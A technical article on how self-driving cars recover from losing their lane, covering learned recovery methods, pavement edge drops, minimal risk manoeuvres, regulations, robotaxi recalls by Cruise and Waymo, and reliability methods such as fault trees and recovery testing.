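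The method is hard to apply to cars, partly because a car, unlike the gripper, cannot move sideways without also driving forwards. The recovery action also weakens as the car gets far from the states in its training data. If the training positions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25 m around the lane centre, the recovery action at 1 m off centre is only about 0.2% as strong as it is at 0.25 m. Strengthening it at every distance could make the car steer too sharply near the lane centre.

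More importantly, the density contains no information about danger. The shortest way back to familiar positions may lead through a ditch or into the path of another vehicle. A car would need a separate safety check on every recovery action.

### Handing back control too early

In *CRRL*, Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026) tested a driving policy paired with a rule-based recovery module. The module takes over after a collision, when the car is off the road, or when it has been almost stationary for more than 50 steps. It then applies one of a few fixed combinations of steering and throttle, some in reverse.

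A causal model, which is a network of assumed causes and effects built from driving logs, estimated the probability of a collision after each action. During training, the policy earned extra reward for recovery actions with a low estimated risk. In one version of the system, the recovery module also used the model while driving to pick the least risky action. The table shows the percentage of time the car spent off the road in the CARLA simulator, averaged over 20 drives per scenario.

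| Policy and recovery module | Straight road | Roundabout | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no recovery | 45.51 | 0.25 | 37.04 |
| Original policy, actions tried in turn | 37.49 | 0.00 | 51.26 |
| Causally trained policy, actions tried in turn | 32.13 | 0.81 | 20.86 |
| Causally trained policy, least risky action | 27.01 | 0.02 | 28.85 |

When Fatima and colleagues compared the two policies with the same module, off-road rates were lower after causal training in two of the three scenarios. At the roundabout, the rate rose from 0.00% to 0.81%, which was also higher than the 0.25% of the original policy without recovery. In discussing this comparison, they write that causal training reduced the rate in all three scenarios, though elsewhere they correctly report a decrease in two. The roundabout increase is small in absolute terms. The best-supported change is the decrease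 at the T-junction, since the difference on the straight road was not statistically significant with the module held constant.

Although the car spent less time off the road with the causally trained policy and the module, it had 155% to 607% more collisions than with the original policy alone, depending on the scenario. On the straight road, collisions rose from 0.85 to 3.95 per drive. Fatima and colleagues call the collision counts too high for safe deployment and attribute the increase mainly to the recovery manoeuvres.

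Part of the problem may be that the module counts a recovery as successful once the car exceeds 5 km/h, even if the car is driving across a field. The original policy then resumes, possibly from a state outside its feasible set. Fatima and colleagues saw the policy repeat the actions that had got the car stuck, and at the T-junction, adding the module increased off-road time from 37% to 51%. It would be better to hand back control only after testing whether the policy can handle the new state, as RPE tries to do.

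### Over the pavement edge

On many roads, the tarmac is higher than the ground beside it, so a car that puts two wheels over the edge has to climb a small step to get back. The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of the Safety Edge Treatment* (2011) describes how this goes wrong. The side of the tyre scrubs along the step, which resists the driver's attempt to steer back, so the driver turns the wheel further. When the tyre climbs the step, the front wheels are turned too far, and the car swerves across the road.

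Suppose the example car's right side is 0.3 m beyond the edge line and its front wheels point two degrees to the left when the tyre climbs the step. At 25 m/s, that angle requires a sideways acceleration of about 7.8 m/s², close to the limit on dry tarmac. The car's left side is 2.0 m from the centre line and reaches it in about 0.7 seconds. At five degrees, the required acceleration would be more than twice what the tyres can provide, and the car would skid.

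At a lower speed of 12.5 m/s, the same two degrees of steering produces only a quarter of the sideways acceleration, and the car takes about 1.4 seconds to reach the centre line. This fits the Federal Highway Administration's warning that drivers who steer back without first slowing down can easily lose control. *The Safety Edge* explains that the car may then hit oncoming traffic, overturn or run off the opposite side of the road.

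According to the Federal Highway Administration's *SafetyEdge* page, rural crashes involving an edge drop are two to four times as likely to be fatal as other crashes on similar roads.

Road builders can reduce the problem cheaply by sloping the edge at 30 degrees, so that a tyre can climb it with less resistance. The Federal Highway Administration's 2011 study compared resurfaced two-lane roads in Georgia and Indiana with and without the slope. It found 5.7% fewer crashes with the slope, but the standard error was also 5.7 percentage points, so the result could easily be due to chance. A later analysis of several states found statistically significant effects. For a self-driving car, how the edge resists the tyre matters more than the exact percentage, because the car will also drive on many roads without the slope.

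### When to stay on the verge

The drop at the pavement's edge is a reason to question any method that rewards the quickest return. Guan and Li's recovery value is higher the sooner the car returns safely. Training could teach the correction to slow the car before steering back, but only if the simulator includes the drop and oncoming traffic.

If the verge ahead is flat and clear, it is usually better for the car to brake there, steering roughly parallel to the road, than to return immediately. At 25 m/s, the example car needs 125 m to stop on wet grass that allows a deceleration of 2.5 m/s². If it has that much room, returning immediately saves only time and adds the risk of a head-on collision. An oncoming car at the same speed would approach it at 50 m/s. The car can instead slow down and then rejoin at low speed through a gap in the traffic, or stay where it is.

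The case for returning is stronger when something solid is in the way. A car braking as hard as the grass allows would still hit a concrete wall 60 m ahead on the verge at about 18 m/s (65 km/h). If the opposite lane is empty and the edge is low, a shallow return is less risky. If the opposite lane is occupied, the car may have to choose the less severe of two crashes, and none of the recovery methods above directly addresses that choice.

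If the left wheels are on tarmac and the right wheels are on grass, hard braking produces more force on the left, which turns the car towards the road. It also uses up grip that the tyres need for steering. Slowing gently with the wheels nearly straight avoids both problems, provided there is enough room.

Engineers could program the simple controller of a Simplex system to slow the car, keep it parallel to the road, and steer back only when it is below a set speed and the other lane is clear. A safety filter could enforce similar limits on steering and treat an occupied oncoming lane as an area the car must not enter.

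Either design first has to detect that a wheel has gone over the edge. A forward-facing camera may not capture the step, but the car's tilt could reveal it. If the wheels are 1.6 m apart, an 8 cm drop under one side tilts the car by about three degrees.

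## When the car should stop, and what robotaxis have done

A car that can neither drive on reliably nor get back into its lane has to end the trip somewhere. The driving that takes it to a minimal risk condition is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. Some risk always remains, because a stopped car is an obstacle and driving to a better stopping place can also cause harm.

### Where to stop

The simplest choice is to brake in the current lane. The car doesn't have to cross another lane, and it needs a reliable path no longer than its braking distance. The danger is that a following driver may hit the stopped car. The table shows how far away that driver must see it to avoid a collision, assuming the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² on a dry road or 4 m/s² on a wet one.

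| Following driver's speed | Distance needed, dry | Distance needed, wet | Impact speed on a wet road if the driver sees the car from 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s (29 km/h) | 17 m | 20 m | No impact |
| 14 m/s (50 km/h) | 37 m | 46 m | No impact |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 90 m | 116 m | 23 m/s (82 km/h) |

A car that stops in its lane on a city street mostly blocks traffic, but on a motorway in fog, the next driver may hit it at almost full speed.

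Slowing down without stopping reduces this risk. If the example car continues at 15 m/s, a driver who comes up behind it at 25 m/s has to slow by only 10 m/s. On a dry road, that driver can begin to react about 23 m behind the car, instead of 90 m behind a stopped one. The car could then drive slowly to an exit or a car park. But reaching an exit 1.5 km away takes 100 seconds at that speed, and a lane estimate with a one-degree heading error stays usable for only 49 m. The car needs a map, a road edge or some other substitute for the lane that stays reliable the whole way.

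A hard shoulder gets the car out of traffic sooner. If the shoulder is 3 m wide and the example car is in the lane beside it, the car has to move 3.25 m sideways to reach the middle of the shoulder. At an average of 0.8 m/s sideways, that takes about four seconds, or 100 m of road at 25 m/s. From the next lane in, it takes more than eight seconds and 210 m. The car also has to find a gap in the traffic, which it may be unable to do if a side camera has failed.

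Even on the shoulder, the car is close to passing traffic. It has 0.6 m of space on each side, and a 2.5 m wide truck in the middle of the next lane would pass about 1.1 m away. Passengers who get out on that side would step almost into the truck's path.

A driverless car can also ask a person in a control centre for help. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which that person gives the car information or advice while its software keeps driving, from remote driving, in which the person does some or all of the driving in real time. If an answer takes 20 seconds to arrive, the example car travels 500 m in that time at 25 m/s. The car must therefore be able to slow down or stop without the answer.

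| Option | City street | Busy motorway | Fog or heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Usually acceptable, though it can block emergency vehicles | Last resort | Very dangerous where traffic stays fast |
| Stop on the shoulder or at the kerb | Good if the space is clear | Good from the nearest lane, harder from an inner one | Safer than the lane, but the car may not detect what is already there |
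| Drive slowly to an exit or car park | Good if the route is short | Best if the path is reliable for long enough | Only with a map or sensor that still works in that weather |
| Ask for remote help | Useful if the car can wait safely | Too slow unless the car has plenty of warning or has already stopped | The helper may see only the same blurred image |

No single option is safest everywhere, so a car that always pulls over or always stops immediately will sometimes do the wrong thing. Its response also has to depend on why it is stopping. After a collision, for example, it may have to stay exactly where it is because somebody could be underneath.

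### What the rules require

SAE International's taxonomy assigns the fallback to a person at Level 3 and to the system at Levels 4 and 5, but it only defines terms and imposes no legal duties. Under its definitions, a fleet vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition by returning to its depot or by stopping on the road.

UN Regulation No. 157 turns similar ideas into law for automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 features for motorway-type roads. It came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. European countries and Japan are among those that apply UN vehicle regulations, but the United States does not.

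The regulation gives missing lane markings and roadworks as examples of unplanned events. As soon as the system detects such an event, it must issue a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over. For a planned event such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does not respond.

The system must keep driving while it waits, although it may slow down. If the driver doesn't take over, the system starts what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. The manoeuvre may start at once if the system or the vehicle has a severe failure. The car then turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill in its lane, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². If the lane markings are not visible, it must follow a path suited to the traffic and the road.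 After it stops, it may not move off without input from the driver.

The example car covers 250 m during the 10-second wait at a constant 25 m/s, and another 78 m while braking at 4 m/s². Under the rule, a car with no visible lane markings therefore has to find an appropriate path for about 330 m, unless it slows down early. A lane estimate with a one-degree heading error keeps the car in its lane for less than a sixth of that distance.

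UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a system for authorising self-driving vehicles and provides for transition demands. The government says it aims to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

In the United States, the most important federal duty in the cases below is the duty to recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, and fix it. For a robotaxi company that owns its whole fleet, a recall usually means updating the cars' software or restricting where they may drive, without bringing them to a garage.

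States decide whether self-driving cars may operate. A 2012 California law requires a self-driving car to be able to come to a complete stop if its technology fails and the operator does not take control. Since July 2026, a later law, Assembly Bill 1777, has required companies that run driverless cars to maintain a dedicated telephone line for emergency services. When an emergency official marks out an area to avoid, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or stay out of it.

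California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, also adopted a broad revision of its rules in April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes stronger safety requirements and enforcement, along with permission to test and deploy heavier vehicles.

### A pullover that dragged a pedestrian

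A safe outcome depends on the car detecting the problem, choosing a suitable response and having a fallback that works. It also depends on the company setting operating limits that keep the car out of conditions it cannot handle.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the car dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

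Cruise told NHTSA that its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and so commanded the car to move out of traffic when it should have stayed still. This fallback caused further harm by moving a car that had already stopped.

Pulling over can be sensible after another vehicle scrapes the side of a car on a fast road. Staying in place is much less risky on a city street, because a driver approaching at 8 m/s needs only about 17 m to stop. If a car may have hit a person, it is safer for the car to stay still until someone confirms that nobody is underneath.

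The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and updated their software so they would stay still after a similar collision. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

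### Too many cars asking for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic.

In its public explanation, Waymo wrote that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the power cut caused so many requests at once that the answers came late.

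Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. If the fleet normally sends five requests a minute, almost no car waits. If a power cut raises that to 40 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the newest request will wait ten minutes for a worker.

According to Waymo, the cars could handle the dark signals. The main failure was in the fallback, remote assistance, which depended on a limited number of people. Testing remote assistance with one car at a time would not reveal this problem, because a power cut causes many requests at once. Operating limits also played a part, since the fleet kept driving in the affected area until Waymo suspended the service.

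Waymo restarted the service the next day. It said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively, and would revise the confirmation procedure, which dated from its early deployment. Both changes reduce the number of requests to remote workers but leave more decisions to the software, so the benefit depends on how often those workers had been correcting a mistake.

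Other events can also affect many cars at once. Along with the power cut, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo's cars disrupted traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks.

### Slowing for a flood, then driving into it

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis*, the flood swept the car into a creek, but nobody was hurt.

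In this case the car detected a possible reason to stop but made the wrong decision and kept going. NHTSA (2026) described the defect similarly in its letter to Waymo, saying that on higher-speed roads the software might let the vehicle slow down and then enter standing water. Waymo's filing gives no reason why the cars slowed without stopping, because the company left the field for the cause blank.

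Slowing down was a reasonable first step. Braking at a comfortable 3 m/s², a car needs 53 m to stop from 40 mph but only about 4 m from 11 mph, so a slow approach gives it more time to examine the water and still leaves room to stop. Stopping for every puddle would create another hazard, particularly on a fast road. However, a camera sees the surface of the water and may give little idea of its depth. The US National Weather Service warns that 30 cm of rushing water can carry away most cars. When a car cannot rule out that depth, it should stop short of the water or turn round.

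The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. On the day of the event, Waymo restricted where and when the cars could operate, using weather controls and changes to their maps. These restrictions make a car less likely to meet a flood on a fast road but, as Waymo described them, do not change what the car does if it meets one.

The restrictions may not have been enough. CBS News reports that in May Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. According to the recall form, dated 6 May 2026, Waymo was still developing the final remedy. In the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), a spokesperson said that the problem concerned flooded lanes on higher-speed roads and that Waymo was working on more software safeguards.

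### Driving into closed motorway lanes

Waymo's cars have also driven into roadworks on freeways, the American term for motorways. The problem led to two recalls in 2026, with further incidents after the first remedy:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned roadworks |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active roadworks |
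| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software on all its driverless vehicles |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| From 1 October | Cars enter closed freeway lanes in 11 more incidents |
| 11 November | The California DMV bars Waymo from the state's freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall over closed lanes |

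The details up to June come from the updated NHTSA *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 2 July. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs, which is a failure of detection. The closures were also planned in advance, so operating limits could have kept the cars off those ramps. After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures.

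The Bay Area incidents are harder to assign to one step. Waymo said the software failed to recognise the construction zone (a detection failure), gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway (a decision failure), or both. It did not say how many incidents each explanation accounts for.

The procedure for lane loss described earlier might not help with a closed lane. The lane can have clear markings, smooth tarmac and no traffic, so a lane detector and a drivable-area detector could both report good conditions. A row of cones, a sign or a schedule of roadworks indicates that the lane is unsafe, and the car has to give that information priority over the painted markings.

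If a car has already entered the zone, slowing down first is a sensible fallback, whether it then stops, waits for help or follows a worker's directions out. Workers may be on foot beside the car, so driving at normal speed is dangerous. Stopping could block a works vehicle, and steering back between the cones at low speed would put the car in front of fast traffic. Braking at 4 m/s², the example car can stop within about 3 m from 5 m/s but needs 78 m from 25 m/s, not counting any delay before the brakes act.

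Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that in May his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway and entered a residential neighbourhood. His account covers a single trip, but it fits Waymo's description of cars that drove through construction zones at speed.

In its June remedy, Waymo improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave the zones higher priority over other hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be inside one. It also improved their response to emergency vehicles, found ways to identify planned closures earlier and expanded what remote assistance could do after a car had entered a zone. Service took longer to return in the Bay Area. At the end of July, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the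 cars would be back on freeways there within days.

The remedy did not solve the problem. Waymo later reported to NHTSA 11 incidents since 1 October in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a French translation of a Reuters report. On 9 November, three cars entered lanes coned off for roadworks, three days after Waymo had changed its operating limits to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes.

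The California DMV also cited an incident with three cars on US Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates it to 5 November. This may be a separate incident, or one of the two dates may be wrong. The DMV's other example was a car that tried to pass police vehicles on Interstate 280 while they were deliberately slowing traffic behind them.

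The DMV called the cars an imminent hazard to public safety. The DMV's order applied only to California, but Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways in every market where it had offered freeway rides. Its cars still drove on surface streets, and it continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. Before the DMV lifts the ban, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

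Waymo filed its second closed-lane recall on 19 November, the same day as another recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reported that Waymo had not finished the remedy for closed lanes when it announced the recalls. Waymo was still working on it the following week.

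The other recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. Before a collision on 8 May, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Just as a lane line is still there when a truck hides it, an officer's signal to stop should stay in force until the officer or other good evidence shows that the car may proceed. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

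In a separate case, NHTSA is examining whether a software update Waymo made in late 2025 stopped its cars from passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights. According to The Straits Times, most of the violations that prompted the new inquiry came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. This case and the freeway incidents are reasons to judge a remedy by how the cars behave afterwards rather than by when the last car received the software.

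### Waymo's safety figures

Waymo argues that its cars are much safer overall than human drivers. Potter reports the company's claim that its cars have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries over the miles they have driven without a human driver. The Los Angeles Times reports that the company also claims, based on 170 million miles, to be 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. If that figure compares crash rates, Waymo's cars have about 92% fewer such crashes per mile.

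These are the company's own comparisons, and the result depends partly on which human drivers and roads it chooses as a benchmark. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) gives some independent evidence of improvement. The newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, but that doesn't show how the cars compare with human drivers.

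The same article reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road. Both findings can be true. If a fleet drives four times as many miles and has three times as many crashes, its crash rate falls by a quarter.

A low crash rate is also weak evidence of how well cars handle closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents that led to its November recall, so those incidents would add nothing to its crash figures, even though the cars drove into places where people could have been working on foot. An operator could have an excellent record over millions of miles and still have a serious weakness in a rare situation.

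## How reliability engineering deals with rare states

Reliability engineering has methods for finding weaknesses that may not appear in crash records. Engineers designed many of these methods for parts that break, but a driving policy can steer a car off the road even when every part works.

### Failing without a fault

In classical reliability work, engineers measure how often each component fails, combine the rates, and add a spare where the result is too high. Suppose a camera fails on average once in 100,000 hours of driving. The chance that it fails during a one-hour trip is 1 in 100,000. If the car has a second camera that fails independently, the chance that both fail during that trip is 1 in 10 billion.

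This doesn't work for a policy that mistakes the edge of an exit for its own lane line. The camera image is sharp, the processor makes no errors, and the network produces the output its training led to. A second copy of the network would make the same mistake with the same image. The policy also has no fixed failure rate, because it fails only in states it can't handle. A car that passes such an exit twice a day encounters the problem 730 times a year, while an identical car in another town may never encounter it.

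Philip Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) matches the parts of a self-driving system with ways of validating them. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, assigned established software methods to vehicle control and a separate safety checker to planning algorithms that involve chance. He put three question marks next to machine learning.

### What the standards require

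ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, covers hardware and software faults. Engineers identify the hazards to the vehicle as a whole, set a safety goal for each, and prevent or control the faults that could violate it. For lane loss, such faults include a loose camera cable and a bug that freezes the lane output.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that a function would be safe if it worked as intended. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, or SOTIF, 2022) covers hazards that arise even without a fault. In ISO 21448's terms, a lane detector that cannot read paint against a low sun has a functional insufficiency, and the low sun is the triggering condition that makes it dangerous. ISO notes that such problems are particularly relevant to machine learning.

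SOTIF sorts driving scenarios into four groups, here with examples for lane loss:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A short gap in the paint that the car bridges safely | Low sun on a bend, which hides the lane for several seconds |
| **Unknown** | An untested pattern of shadows that the car would handle | A dangerous situation that nobody on the team has met or imagined |

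According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of methods for creating test scenarios, the goal is to make the group of unknown hazardous scenarios as small as possible. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the process clause by clause. Engineers specify the function and its operational design domain, assess the hazards, and look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. They test the known hazardous scenarios and then explore for unknown ones. If the risk is too high at any stage, they change the system and repeat the work. After release, they look for further problems in operation and feed them back into the process.

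The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the risk that remains, but it does not set an acceptable number or probability of hazardous scenarios, so each company has to justify its own limit.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI components. It gives few detailed requirements because the technology varies widely and changes quickly. It concentrates on how to argue that a particular system is safe, and also covers the safety analysis of datasets. For lane loss, a team would have to explain why its training data contain enough examples of glare, worn paint and unmarked roads, and what the network does when there are too few.

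UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, centers on the safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, UL 4600 prescribes the topics a safety case must address and accounts for the possibility that nobody is available to deal with a fault. A driverless car's safety case therefore cannot rely on asking a driver to take over. However, Underwriters Laboratories states that the standard does not set performance criteria or acceptable levels of risk.

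ISO 21448 applies to Levels 3 to 5, but *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that it and ISO 26262 are insufficient for those levels. The paper adds UL 4600 and ISO 5083, a document on automated driving systems. ISO lists ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

### From one table row to a fault tree

In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways in which each part or function can go wrong and follow the consequences. One row for lane loss might look like this:

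| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception reports no usable lane | Low sun shines into the front camera | On a bend of 500 m radius, a car steering straight at 25 m/s crosses the line in 1.2 s | Lane confidence drops, and the camera stops detecting vehicles that the radar still tracks | Slow down and follow the lane on an HD map |

The row requires the team to name a fallback and ask whether it can start within 1.2 seconds. But it covers only one failure, so it doesn't show what happens if the fallback fails too.

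A fault tree starts with the hazard and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. In this small example, the hazard is that the car drifts out of its lane and nothing corrects it. Either of two branches is enough to cause it:

- The car loses the lane and has no working fallback. Both of these must happen:
  - Perception reports no lane, which happens once per 1,000 km.
  - The fallback fails, which happens in 1% of cases.
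- The car follows a false lane. Both of these must happen:
  - Perception reports the wrong line as the lane, say once per 20,000 km.
  - The cross-check with other sources misses the error, say half the time.

When a hazard requires two events, engineers multiply the rate of the first by the probability of the second. If a car loses the lane once per 1,000 km and its fallback fails 1% of the time, this branch produces one hazard per 100,000 km. When either of two branches can cause a hazard, engineers add their rates. The false-lane branch produces one hazard per 40,000 km, so the total is 3.5 per 100,000 km, or about one every 29,000 km.

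In this example, false lanes are 20 times rarer than lane losses but cause more than twice as many hazards, because they often don't trigger the fallback. A better cross-check would help more than a perfect fallback, which would only increase the distance between hazards from 29,000 km to 40,000 km.

### When glare blinds the fallback too

Multiplying 1% by the rate of lane loss assumes that the fallback is no more likely to fail during a lane loss than at other times. Suppose instead that glare causes every lane loss, and that the fallback locates the car on the map with the same camera. If glare also makes the fallback fail in half of those lane losses, the hazard occurs once per 2,000 km, 50 times as often as first calculated. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

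Glare doesn't have to cause many of the lane losses to spoil the result. The table assumes that the fallback fails in half of the losses due to glare and in 1% of the others, and it leaves out false lanes:

| Share of lane losses due to glare | Average distance between hazards |
|---|---|
| None | 100,000 km |
| 2% | about 51,000 km |
| 10% | about 17,000 km |
| All | 2,000 km |

A shared cause behind only one lane loss in 50 nearly doubles the hazard rate. Other shared causes could include a power supply, an outdated map or a gap in the training data used for two networks. A fallback with a different kind of sensor removes some of these, but a LiDAR system that locates the car on the same outdated map would still lead it into a closed lane.

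Tests of the fallback can also miss a common cause of failure. If engineers switch off the lane output in software, the camera still works, so a fallback that needs the camera passes the test. To find the shared weakness, they have to reproduce the glare itself, with a bright light on a test track or a realistic simulation of its effect on the camera. They should record whether the detector and the fallback fail together.

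### Testing recovery from chosen starting points

A good driving policy seldom strays far enough in an ordinary test drive for engineers to see whether it can recover, so they can start the car off course instead. Kieto saw a policy return to the road but did not measure how often it failed to, and has proposed a test to measure the failure rate.

Each trial would start 1, 2 or 3 m to the left or right of the lane centre, with the car parallel to the lane or turned 15 or 30 degrees either way. This gives 30 combinations of position and heading. The side of the example car is 15 cm over the line when the car is 1 m off centre, and the whole car is outside the lane at 3 m.

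The car recovers if, within 5 seconds and without a collision, it gets to less than 0.5 m from the lane centre and less than 5 degrees from the lane's direction, and stays within both limits for 1 second. Kieto would record the recovery rate and the time taken for each combination.

At low speed, the one-second hold is slightly too short. A car moving at 8 m/s with a heading error just under 5 degrees drifts sideways at about 0.7 m/s and takes 1.4 seconds to cross the 1 m wide target zone, so it could pass the test and then drift out the other side of the lane. A hold of two or three seconds would catch most such cases.

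The starting states also have to suit the speed. If a car is heading away from the lane at 30 degrees and 8 m/s, a turn with 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration takes it almost 3 m further out before it is parallel to the road again. At 25 m/s, it would travel about 10 m further out even with 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration, so no driver could recover from many of those starts. Engineers can tell a poor policy from an impossible task by running the same starts with a controller that knows the car's exact state and the surface grip.

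Engineers can then plot the recovery rate against the size of the deviation. Suppose a policy recovers in 99% of trials at 1 m, 90% at 2 m and 30% at 3 m. The average of 73% is not very informative, because it depends on how many trials started at each distance. The curve shows where the policy stops being dependable and a fallback should take over. A fallback that stops the car safely on the verge would fail Kieto's criterion, so a test of the whole car should count safe stops as a separate outcome.

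The same starts can help explain why a policy recovers. Kieto suggests comparing policies trained on three sets of recordings: one in which every recording begins exactly in the lane centre, one with the small random offsets used for the released policy, and one with deliberate recovery drives. If the second policy recovers much better than the first, it probably learned something from the small offsets that carries over to large ones. Kieto also suggests removing the simulator's lane points, or making them noisy or late, to see how much the policy depends on them.

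Lane loss can be part of each trial. Koopman's slides describe a method that alters messages inside a vehicle's network during operation while a monitor checks for unsafe behaviour. It uncovered software that mishandled infinite values, accepted old data or went wrong when the clock jumped. A lane-loss test can use similar faults:

| Injected fault | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The lane output disappears for 0.3, 2 or 14 seconds | Whether the car can bridge short gaps and slows down or stops in long ones |
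| The last lane stays frozen but arrives with new time stamps | Whether the software notices outdated information |
| The reported lane shifts 1 m to the right | Whether the cross-check catches a false lane |
| The lane's curvature becomes infinite | Whether an impossible value reaches the steering |
| Blur, haze or glare covers the image | Whether perception and the fallback fail together |

An end-to-end policy may not produce a separate lane estimate that engineers can alter, so they have to change the image or erase the lane markings from the simulated road.

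A full test of 30 starts under four conditions, normal driving and three kinds of lane loss, has 120 combinations. Running each combination 100 times, for up to 6 seconds per trial, takes at most 20 hours of simulated driving, which one simulator could complete in a day at real-time speed.

### What 3,000 successes prove

If a car has a probability p of failing each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 0.1%, it would pass all of 3,000 trials about 5% of the time. Engineers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is 3/n, so supporting the fault tree's 1% figure takes about 300 such trials.

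Each failure raises the limit:

| Failures in 3,000 trials | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.35% |

The trials have to be independent. If a simulator produces the same drive every time from the same start, 100 repeats count as one trial. Suppose the 3,000 trials come from only 30 places on the road, and the policy always succeeds or always fails at a given place. The team then has 30 independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%, almost a hundred times higher than with 3,000. Changing the policy to pass a failed trial also reduces the number of valid trials, because the earlier successes came from an older version and the repaired trial is no longer a fair sample.

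The result also applies only to the states the team sampled. Three thousand recoveries on dry tarmac don't establish the failure rate on wet grass. Even if the tests include wet grass, the overall failure rate depends on how often each state was tested, which may differ from how often it occurs on the road.

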